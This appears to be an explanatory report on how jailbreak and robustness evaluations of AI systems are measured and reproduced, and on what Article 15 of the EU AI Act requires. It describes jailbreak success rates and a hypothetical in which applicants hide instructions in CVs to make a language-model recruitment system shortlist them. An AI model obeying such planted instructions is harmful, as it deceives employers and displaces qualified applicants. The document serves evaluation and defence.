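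An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. By the same calculation, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100, even if the model never does anything harmful.

An average success rate can't be used in this way when test cases differ in difficulty, as they seemed to for Opus 4.5. Two models could each have an average success rate of 1% per try across 100 requests. On the first model, every request might have a 1% chance of working on each try, so after 100 tries at each request, the attacker can expect to succeed on about 63 of them. On the second, one request might always work and the other 99 never work, so the attacker succeeds on one request however often they try.

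Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect by giving a small Llama 2 model 50 unmodified harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. When the model answered each request once, the success rate was 0% by all three judges. When it answered each request 100 times, the rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

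They also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on another model. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64% of requests, while the fictional scenario had one try and succeeded on 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The team didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

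The effect of temperature also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 different sampling settings and collected 49 answers per request for each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough to make at least one success likely in 49 tries. An evaluator who tested single answers would therefore find a much smaller effect of temperature than one who allowed 49 tries.

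In a fair comparison, researchers try the plain request as many times as the attack, at the same settings. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the attack helped or the model would have complied anyway after enough tries.

### Small test sets

Even if two teams match every setting, their scores can differ by chance. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 of 100 randomly chosen test cases. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is

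(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.10 and n = 100, this becomes (0.1192 ± 0.0619)/1.0384, which gives a range of about 5.5% to 17.4%.

If a second team counts 16 successes in 100 new cases, that doesn't show the first team was wrong, since a difference of that size often arises by chance. Narrowing the range takes many more cases. Even with 40 successes in 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval is 7.4% to 13.3%.

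The Wilson interval is also useful when an attack never succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for single answers on 50 requests, which gives an interval from 0% to about 7%. Their 50% result after 100 tries per request has an interval from 37% to 63%.

A score's confidence interval depends on the number of independent test cases. Ten requests with 100 tries each don't amount to 1,000 independent cases, because the tries show a lot about those ten requests and little about any others. The interval doesn't account for mistakes by the judge or bias in the choice of requests, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

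### Models that change or disappear

The provider of a commercial model can change it between two tests. In JailbreakBench's first results, GCG, a gradient-based attack, had a 47% success rate on GPT-3.5. After the benchmark published its attack prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, according to the notes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The notes call safety patches the likely cause, but outsiders can't confirm this. If OpenAI did patch its models, users were better off, but nobody could obtain the original score again.

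The new test took place in June 2024. Few good measurements of such changes exist. To make one, evaluators would have to send the same prompts to the same named model at regular intervals and save the answers.

Providers also withdraw models. CAISI's figures of 11% and 81% apply to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and once a provider withdraws such a version, outside teams can't run either test on it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because providers often update or withdraw them without notice. The researchers also found that sending harmful material to commercial models for judging often got their accounts suspended, which can leave a study with incomplete results.

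### Missing prompts and calculations

If evaluators don't publish their test requests, a second team has to write its own, which may be easier or harder. JailbreakBench's results suggest how much this matters, because its requests come from several sources. Against the Vicuna model, the PAIR attack succeeded on 58% of the requests written by the benchmark's designers, 83% of those from the AdvBench collection, and 81% of those from HarmBench and a related competition. The source hardly mattered for the GCG attack, whose rates were 80%, 83% and 78%. The groups are small, with only 45 requests from the older collections. Still, a team that replaced unpublished requests with its own could get a score that differs by 25 points without having made a mistake.

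Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. Other researchers usually can't correct the reported rates unless the original team logged every attempt.

The thesis behind the work by Nguyen and colleagues is careful, but it doesn't fully specify which answers each judge received. Its scoring equation also omits the step that converts ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale, so a team that followed the equation as written would apply the success threshold of 0.5 to the wrong scale. The researchers point out both problems themselves.

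### The minimum record for a rerun

Another team needs the items below to rerun a test of a language model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend most of them.

| Item | Can evaluators supply it for a closed commercial model? |
|---|---|
| The exact model that they tested | No, only its name, version label and the test dates |
| The system prompt, filters and tools around the model | Only the parts that they wrote or can see |
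| Temperature, answer length, seed and other sampling settings | Only those that the provider lets them set or see |
| The hardware and software that ran the model | No |
| Every test case and attack prompt, word for word | Yes |
| The attack code, with its library version, settings, limits and stopping rule | Yes |
| The judge's exact version, instructions, temperature and threshold, and the answers it received | Yes, unless the judge is also a closed model |
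| Every attempt, with the model's answer and the judge's verdict | Yes |
| The scoring code, including the denominator and the number of tries per case | Yes |

For an open-weight model, evaluators can supply everything needed to reproduce a score, including a copy of the model. For an image classifier, they also need to identify the exact images. AttackBench does this with a hash, a short code computed from each image file that changes if anyone alters the file.

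Evaluators of a closed model can't supply the model itself or the provider's hidden instructions and filters. They can name a dated version, but they can't prove that the provider left it unchanged, and they can't keep it available after the provider withdraws it. Saving all the model's answers is the most useful thing they can do, because a second team can then apply a different judge to them, look for mistakes and recalculate the score, even years after the model is withdrawn. That team still can't check whether the model would have given the same answers again.

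## What does Article 15 of the EU AI Act require to be measured?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it contains no pass mark, list of attacks or named benchmark. The duty applies to the provider, the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Until European standards specify these details, each provider has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

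Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It qualifies if the Act lists its use as high-risk, and the listed uses fall in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. It also qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an independent body must already assess under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

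None of these providers has to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules to give standards bodies more time. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to safety components in products from 2 August 2028. A system in service before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act leaves most of the AI requirements for cars, aircraft and trains to the laws for those industries, so a classifier that reads road signs for a car would not fall directly under Article 15.

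### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Under the Act's preamble, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A tumour detector may therefore need a higher level than a program that sorts job applications, and the level may rise as technology improves.

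Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It sets no deadline and doesn't require the Commission to build a benchmark, approve one or set a pass mark.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. (Article 13 separately requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity.) The choice of metric can change the picture completely. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are qualified. A recruitment system shortlists 80 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified:

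| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | (60 + 880) / 1,000 | 94% |
| Precision: share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Recall: share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted | 60 / 100 | 60% |

If 10% of applicants are qualified, a system that rejects everybody is 90% accurate but useless. A provider could truthfully declare 94% accuracy without telling an employer that the system rejects 40% of qualified applicants. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that the right metric depends on which mistakes matter most. A filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, even if it leaves out some acceptable videos. A shop trying to detect thieves may accept false alarms to get high recall.

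Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans for this. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must also prevent or reduce harmful feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system that favours graduates of one university may lead an employer to hire more of them, and then learn from those decisions to favour them even more. A one-off test can't detect this, so the provider has to monitor the system over time.

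Paragraph 5 deals with attackers. High-risk systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The paragraph names five problems that providers must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a ready-made component used in training
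- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The measures must aim to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. An ordinary robustness benchmark covers a small part of this, because it tests adversarial examples and its score mainly shows how well the system prevents attacks from working. Two systems with the same 5% attack success rate may differ greatly in whether anyone notices the successful attacks and how quickly the provider can repair the damage.

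### Which paragraph covers adversarial robustness?

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act treats the two separately. Nolte and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness falls mainly under cybersecurity in paragraph 5, while the robustness requirement in paragraph 4 mainly concerns unintentional problems. The wording supports their reading, since paragraph 5 mentions adversarial examples and paragraph 4 doesn't mention attackers.

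On this reading, the tests described so far relate to the Act as follows:

| Measurement | Main paragraph |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, precision and recall | 1 and 3 |
| Accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur or fog | 4 |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 5 |
| Success rate of prompt injection | 5 |
| Success rate of jailbreaks | 5, if the user counts as an unauthorised third party |

A provider that submitted only a RobustBench score as evidence of "robustness" would therefore address the wrong paragraph of Article 15. The score wouldn't show, for example, whether a diagnostic system still works after a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine.

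Tamponi and colleagues use "robustness" differently. Like most technical papers, theirs divides the Act's robustness requirement into adversarial and natural robustness, and it cites an international standard that lists adversarial data among the threats to a system's performance. This usage makes sense for designing tests, but Nolte and colleagues interpret the law better. The European committee writing the standards has also put adversarial testing in its cybersecurity draft.

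The two paragraphs still overlap. An image classifier that gives the right answer under every change of up to 8/255 also gives it under any random noise within that limit. Proof of resistance to attack can therefore count towards paragraph 4, though only for small pixel changes. Resistance to random noise doesn't prove resistance to attack, as the digit-reading networks trained on random noise showed.

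Whether paragraph 5 covers jailbreaks is less clear. Someone who hides instructions in a document is plainly a third party. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use it, though not to make it break its rules, and "unauthorised" could refer to either the use or the rule-breaking. The draft cybersecurity standard defines both attacks typed directly into a system and attacks hidden in other material, which suggests that its drafters consider both relevant, but a court could still read the Act differently.

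### Does the Commission's duty extend to attacks?

Paragraph 1 names accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but paragraph 2 asks the Commission to encourage ways to measure "accuracy and robustness" and "any other relevant performance metrics". If adversarial robustness belongs to cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues read the Act, the duty to encourage benchmarks may not cover the tests that researchers have spent most effort on.

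One could argue that the omission is deliberate, because the legislators had just listed all three qualities. If so, "other performance metrics" might mean things like speed, or error rates for different groups of people.

But robust accuracy is a performance metric, because it is accuracy measured on attacked inputs. Paragraph 5 also describes attackers as trying to alter a system's "performance", and Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 2 as extending to cybersecurity when they discuss future benchmarks. This broader reading seems better for tests that count wrong answers or harmful actions. The term "performance metric" is harder to apply to how quickly a company responds to an attack, which measures the company more than the system.

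The question may matter little in practice, because paragraph 2 obliges the Commission only to encourage benchmarks and does not stop it from supporting security benchmarks as well. The question could matter if the Commission had to justify its spending, or if somebody complained that it had done too little.

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write specifications for accuracy and robustness, which it lists as separate items. A standard can require a provider to test its system against attacks without supplying any of the test cases, attack code or scoring programs that make up a benchmark. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues read paragraph 2 of Article 15 as acknowledging that benchmarks and measurement methods were still lacking and that the Commission was working with stakeholders to develop them.

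### What level is enough?

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues point out that these are different thresholds. Suppose a provider can offer a hospital one of two classifiers. The first gets 95% of X-rays right today but would get only 80% right after an equipment upgrade. For the second, the figures are 93% and 88%. If resilience must be as high as possible, the provider should offer the second, even if the hospital plans no upgrade and would be better served by the first.

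Taken literally, "as possible" would also require providers to keep adding backup systems regardless of cost. A more sensible reading counts cost and lost accuracy among the limits on what is possible, which brings the two thresholds close together. Still, a provider that chose the less resilient design should expect to explain why. Paragraph 5 has a similar problem, because it first requires resilience without qualification and then requires only that technical solutions be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

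The Act doesn't define performing "consistently" either, as Nolte and colleagues note. It could mean that a system gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, or that its average score stays the same from year to year. For security, even the second meaning is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier has 54% robust accuracy when it goes on sale. A year later it still scores 54% on the original attacks, but researchers have published a new attack that lowers its accuracy to 30%. The classifier hasn't changed, so its performance is consistent in one sense, but it is now less secure for the people who depend on it. Since paragraph 1 covers the whole lifecycle, the provider can't safely rely on the old score.

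The law also regulates systems, whereas most benchmarks test models, a difference that Nolte and colleagues stress. The duties in paragraphs 1, 4 and 5 apply to "high-risk AI systems", although paragraph 5 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the "AI model" err. The rest of a system, such as the car around a classifier, may catch the model's mistakes or add weaknesses of its own. A model's score is therefore useful evidence about one component, but the provider still has to test the whole system.

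Tamponi and colleagues think no single definition of robustness can settle these questions. A technical report on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. They suggest that evaluators first specify what must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on how people will use the system, what data it processes and what kind of model it contains. A medical scanner's software may need to cope with different machines, patient sizes and radiation doses. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

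They propose general standards for terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a shared collection of benchmarks and good practice that providers add to over time. This would give providers much clearer instructions than Article 15 does, but it would take time. A provider with a say over which changes are "relevant" also has an incentive to leave out the ones its system can't handle, so an outside assessor would need to check the choice of tests as well as the results.

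### The standards in December 2026

Companies usually rely on harmonised standards to find out what EU product law requires in practice. These are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they must justify their own methods.

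| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft circulated for comment in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project started in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started in August 2026 |

EN 18286 is the only one of the four with legal effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. But BSI (2026), the British standards body, says it matches Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It can help a company organise its testing, including checks on each AI system's design, but it doesn't create a presumption that the system itself meets Article 15.

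The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is much closer to the subject and is meant to support paragraph 5. Its contents include adversarial testing, with separate clauses on choosing the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. Other clauses cover red-team testing, the events after which a system should be retested, and acceptance criteria. Published benchmark scores are hard to compare because these choices vary, so a requirement to settle and document them would be an improvement.

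The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is good enough. It probably won't set many numerical pass marks. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for different thresholds for medical devices, recruitment programs and border controls. The introduction states that no measures can stop every attack. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

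Some of the draft's definitions would affect what evaluators count. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour by the AI *system*. An altered picture that a classifier mislabels wouldn't meet this definition if another component corrected the mistake. A large sticker might not meet it either, because the change isn't small. The draft also has a broader term, "model evasion", which doesn't limit the size of the change, and it defines prompt injection separately. These definitions may change, since the draft carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard.

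It is hard to tell which draft standard covers accuracy and robustness. For a time it was Part 2 of prEN 18229. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" and dates its latest stage 5 May 2026. A guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, also refers providers to that draft. But by July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed transparency as the subject of Part 2.

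An older entry from DIN, the German standards body, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. A later DIN entry for the same project number keeps the old title, but its summary is about transparency. On 4 August 2026 the committee began two new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. The committee therefore seems to have split the subject in two and given Part 2 to transparency, leaving the old title in some catalogues. This is an inference, but it fits all the records. Someone who orders the new draft of Part 2 for advice on robustness will probably receive a document about transparency.

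DIN listed no draft text for Part 4 or Part 5 in late August. The projects started less than sixteen months before the first application date, and in that time the committee has to write the standards, consult on them and get them approved. The Commission then has to cite them. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems may well have to comply with paragraph 4 before any harmonised standard on robustness exists.

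International standards fill only part of the gap. ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Sampling many possible inputs suits paragraph 4, where the aim is to measure how often ordinary variation causes mistakes. It suits paragraph 5 less well, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

Outsiders also have trouble following or checking this work. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often use other definitions of robustness. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of harmonised AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

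### Testing a recruitment system

COMPL-AI, a set of tests for language models released in 2024 by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, was an early attempt to connect the Act to existing benchmarks. It turns the Act's broad principles, such as technical robustness and safety, into more specific technical requirements and uses benchmarks to produce a score for each one. These scores carry no presumption of compliance, because COMPL-AI isn't a harmonised standard.

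Suppose a company builds a recruitment system around a language model. The system extracts the text from each CV, the model rates the applicant, and a recruiter sees the 80 highest-rated names. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the rules will apply from December 2027.

COMPL-AI's robustness tests check, among other things, whether a model still answers correctly when someone rewords a question or introduces small errors, and whether its answers are consistent with one another. The company would have good reason to choose another model if the result was poor, but a good result would be weak evidence for paragraph 4 because the questions aren't about job applications. The company would still need to know whether an applicant's rating changes when the same CV arrives as a scan, in two columns or with a few spelling mistakes. Even if the model handles all of these well, the software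 that extracts the text might mix up the columns.

The security tests in the original suite check whether a user can make the model reveal its instructions, abandon its task or break rules it has been given. They use attacks collected in advance, so they have the weakness of every static set. They also miss attacks from job applicants, who don't talk to the model but control the text of their CVs. An applicant could hide an instruction there that a recruiter wouldn't notice. This is prompt injection by a third party, which paragraph 5 clearly covers.

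The accuracy figure that paragraph 3 requires wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the earlier example, the system made the right decision for 940 of 1,000 applicants. Suppose that 100 unqualified applicants plant instructions in their CVs, and ten of them get onto the shortlist as a result, without displacing anyone. Accuracy falls only from 94% to 93%, but precision falls from 75% to 67%, and one in nine people on the shortlist is there because of an attack.

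A test for paragraph 5 would therefore use the whole system, including the text extraction and any filters. Evaluators could take 200 realistic CVs from unqualified applicants that the system rejects, plant instructions in them, and count how many reach the shortlist. Some of the attacks should be adaptive, and the evaluators should state how many tries they had and what they knew about the system. If none of the 200 succeeded, the upper end of the Wilson interval would still be a success rate of 1.9% for similar CVs and attacks.

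Even this test would leave out much of what Article 15 requires. It wouldn't show whether someone could poison the hiring records the system learns from, whether the company would notice an attack, or whether the system would perform as well after the next model update. The company would need separate evidence for each of these.

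## Why must evidence for regulators be reproducible, and need it be public?

Suppose the recruitment company plants instructions in 200 CVs that its system would otherwise reject, and four reach the shortlist. It reports an attack success rate of 2%. An employer who did not see the test will use that figure to decide how closely to check the shortlists. Years later, an inspector who did not see the test either may use the same figure to decide whether the company broke the law.

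The AI Act doesn't require a provider to make sure that a second team can reproduce the figure from its materials. But providers must keep records, declare their results and prove compliance when an authority asks, and a figure that nobody can check is a poor basis for any of this. These duties are from the 2024 text, which the Digital Omnibus amended in July 2026, so a company relying on them should check the current wording of each article.

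### From the test to the dispute

The company must compile a technical file before it can sell the system. The European Commission's *Annex 4*, as worded before the amendment, requires the file to describe the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics for robustness. The file must also contain "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

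A signature shows who vouches for the 2%, but it doesn't help anyone repeat the test. The annex doesn't define how detailed a log has to be, and it requires information about the test data but not the data themselves. A company could arguably comply by filing a signed report of four successful attacks in 200 CVs, with a bare list of results. But its own engineers need the test to be repeatable too. If they replace the text-extraction software six months later and a new test gives 5%, they have to run the old CVs through the new system to tell whether the change did any damage or somebody just wrote better attacks.

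Next, under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment system decides whether the system complies. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the company checks its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process matches the file. No outsider has to see the 2% before the system goes on sale. The same procedure applies in seven of the eight listed areas of high-risk use, including education, law enforcement and border control.

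In the eighth area, biometrics (such as facial recognition), a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products under EU law. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, which usually also involves a notified body.

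Under Annex VII, a notified body can demand more evidence, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can also obtain the test data and, as a last resort, the trained model. If it can't rerun the provider's test, it has to spend time and money designing another. When a provider assesses itself, a bad test can support the declaration of conformity without anyone noticing.

Under Article 13, the company must then state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and that the employer can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, in the Act's preamble, urges providers to communicate this clearly and without "misleading statements". An employer that expects 50 applicants to plant instructions would take a stated rate of 2% to mean one bad entry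 on the shortlist, and might decide that a recruiter's quick look is enough. If the real rate is 9%, it should expect four or five. Article 13 gives the employer no right to see the test CVs or the logs, so the employer must either trust the company or run its own test.

The same recital refers to EU law on legal metrology, which covers instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps. An inspector can check a scale by putting a known weight on it, without asking how the manufacturer tested it. There is no equivalent of the known weight for AI robustness, and for now the nearest substitute is the provider's own test materials.

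Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market, a period also given in the consultancy ADVISORI's guide, *Precise technical documentation for EU AI Act compliance*. But the article doesn't require the company to keep a working copy of the system, and a company that rents its language model from another firm may have no copy to keep. If that firm withdraws the model after 18 months, the company will have to keep the file for more than eight years after it can no longer rerun the test. If the company saves the text extracted from each CV, the model's rating and the resulting shortlist, an inspector could still recount the successes.

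Now suppose a rejected applicant complains to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority plants instructions in 200 CVs of its own, and 18 (9%) reach the shortlist. The difference from the company's result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% Wilson intervals, 0.8% to 5.0% for the company and 5.8% to 13.8% for the authority, do not overlap.

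The authority may have used better attacks, which might not mean that the company broke any rule. The system may have become weaker since the first test, in which case the company may have failed to keep its performance consistent. Or the 2% may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the company ran several tests and reported the best result. Rerunning the company's test on two versions of the system would help to separate these explanations:

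| Rerun of the company's 200 CVs | About 2% | About 9% |
|---|---|---|
| On the version originally tested | The company's figure was right | The figure was wrong, or the record is incomplete |
| On the current version, if the first rerun gave 2% | The authority's attacks are probably stronger | The system has probably become weaker |

Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where it needs them. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. But the authority can't see the test CVs if the company has deleted them, and Article 18 doesn't list test data among the things the company must keep.

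Article 16 comes closest to requiring reproducible evidence, because it obliges the provider to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. A signed report with nothing to rerun doesn't demonstrate much, though a court might still accept it. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note that a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An honest company has as much reason to worry about this as a dishonest one, because even if its 2% was accurate, a company that can't rerun the test will struggle to show that the authority got a different result only by using stronger attacks.

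A provider whose AI system still runs has little excuse for giving regulators evidence that nobody can repeat. Regulators in other fields do rely on such evidence. Nobody repeats a large drug trial to settle a dispute about it, and inspectors examine the protocol, the patient records and the analysis instead. A provider could argue that good records should be enough for AI too, and they are the best anyone can offer for a language model that its developer has withdrawn. But putting 200 CVs through a working program is quick and cheap, and no patients are at risk.

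### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act is more specific about adversarial testing for the largest general-purpose models. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 15 has no such wording and leaves the choice of test to the provider.

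Article 55 doesn't require reproducibility either, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does expect it. The Code is a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter lists reproducibility, along with internal and external validity, as a quality of rigorous evaluations. A provider can show reproducibility by, for example, having independent third parties repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the evaluation data, code and details of the test environment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An evaluation could therefore meet the Code's expectation without any test cases becoming public.

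If the recruitment system runs on one of these models and the model's developer has signed the Code, the developer has promised reproducible evaluations. The recruitment company has made no such promise, although its product helps decide who gets an interview. The developer's evaluations are not a substitute, because they concern dangers such as help with weapons and may not show whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in a CV.

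### Tests and audits

Even if an inspector reruns the test and gets 2%, somebody still has to decide what the figure proves. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between a test, which records how a system behaves under particular conditions, and an audit, which assesses whether the evidence supports a specific claim. They advise stating the claim before weighing the evidence. The recruitment company's claim might be that the whole system keeps at least 95% of unqualified applicants off the shortlist when they plant instructions in English-language CVs. Without the threshold, nobody can tell whether 2% is a pass. The claim also needs to specify English, because an employer in Warsaw might otherwise rely on a result that doesn't cover Polish CVs.

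To find out what such audits need, the researchers screened 2,890 publications and derived 43 requirements from the 74 they kept. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the ratings, and the researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and dependence on suppliers. It would apply to a company that rents its language model and can't stop the supplier from changing it.

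This is good evidence that people in the field want audits of this kind. It doesn't show that the audits work because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real one. To reduce irrelevant results, they limited their database search to publications that mentioned both practitioners and interviews or surveys, which probably excluded much of the technical research on attacks.

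Besides black-box and white-box access, the paper describes "outside-the-box" access for auditors, which covers the code, documentation, data and internal test results. An auditor checking the 2% would probably learn more from the company's logs and test CVs than from billions of parameters, so white-box access alone isn't enough.

Evidence also goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in the data, the model and the conditions of use as reasons to reassess a system. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not after a change that the provider planned and documented in the original file. For planned changes, the provider's own rerun of its old test may be the only check.

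### Reproducible by an authority or by anyone

A government laboratory bound to secrecy can reproduce a result without making anything public. Equally, a company can put "2%" in a press release without making the figure any easier to check. The Act gives different people access to different parts of the evidence:

| | Employer | Authority | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared robustness level | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many listed uses |
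| Test reports and logs | No right of access | Yes | No right of access |
| Test data | No right of access | Yes, where necessary | No right of access |
| Source code | No right of access | As a last resort | No right of access |

The public can see the declared level because Article 49 and Annex VIII require providers of systems for many listed uses to register them in an EU database and upload the instructions for use. Providers don't upload the instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration or border control. A job applicant should be able to look up the 2% for a recruitment system but will have no way to check it.

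### The case for public evidence

Public evidence could help buyers compare products only if it came from a common test. If one company reports 2% on its own CVs and a rival reports 5% on different ones, an expert with both files could explain why the tests differ but might still not know which system is more robust. VentureBeat's comparison of four AI companies had this problem, while RobustBench avoids it by running the same attacks on every model. Helping buyers compare products is therefore a good reason to have a public benchmark with public scores, but a weak reason to publish every provider's file.

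Publishing scores without a common test could do harm. A company that attacks its own system hard and reports that 9% of attacks succeed will look worse than a rival that tries a few old attacks and reports 2%. Both companies then have a reason to choose easy tests.

Outsiders can also find faults that the original testers missed. One set of "harmful" requests was public, so Chouldechova and colleagues could object to a question in it about dating apps. Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen defences that had passed peer review, and public code makes this kind of work much quicker. An authority with a few specialists and many systems to supervise is unlikely to study one company's test so closely.

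The best argument for making evidence public seems to be that outsiders have repeatedly caught faults in tests, and a faulty test misleads everyone who relies on it. Outsiders can't fairly compare this record with that of confidential inspections, because they can't count the faults that inspectors find in private. Publication also doesn't guarantee scrutiny, as RobustML's shortage of volunteers showed.

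Publishing the evidence would also make people less dependent on the provider, which matters when the provider chooses the attacks, runs the test, judges the results and declares that its own system complies. But rerunning the provider's test repeats the provider's choices and misses any attacks it left out. A more independent check requires someone else to choose the attacks, which an authority or a hired laboratory can do in private. However, an authority may never review a given system's evidence, so the argument for publishing it is strongest for self-assessed systems that inspectors are unlikely to reach.

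Small firms would also benefit from public tests. A company with ten employees could use a published set of invented CVs and its scoring code instead of paying specialists to build a test. It would gain much less from a competitor's test logs.

People affected by a system are in a weaker position. An applicant who loses a place on a shortlist because somebody else planted an instruction cannot tell that this happened. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in some decisions, but not to the test results. Few applicants would read the logs, but a trade union or a university could investigate on behalf of many of them. To do so, it would need to know what the company tested and how it counted successes.

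### Confidentiality, trade secrets and fit

Article 78 obliges authorities, notified bodies and others who apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. This limits what an authority can publish from the company's file, so the public can't expect to receive the evidence through the regulator. The article doesn't stop the company from publishing its own test, so it isn't an argument against making the evidence public.

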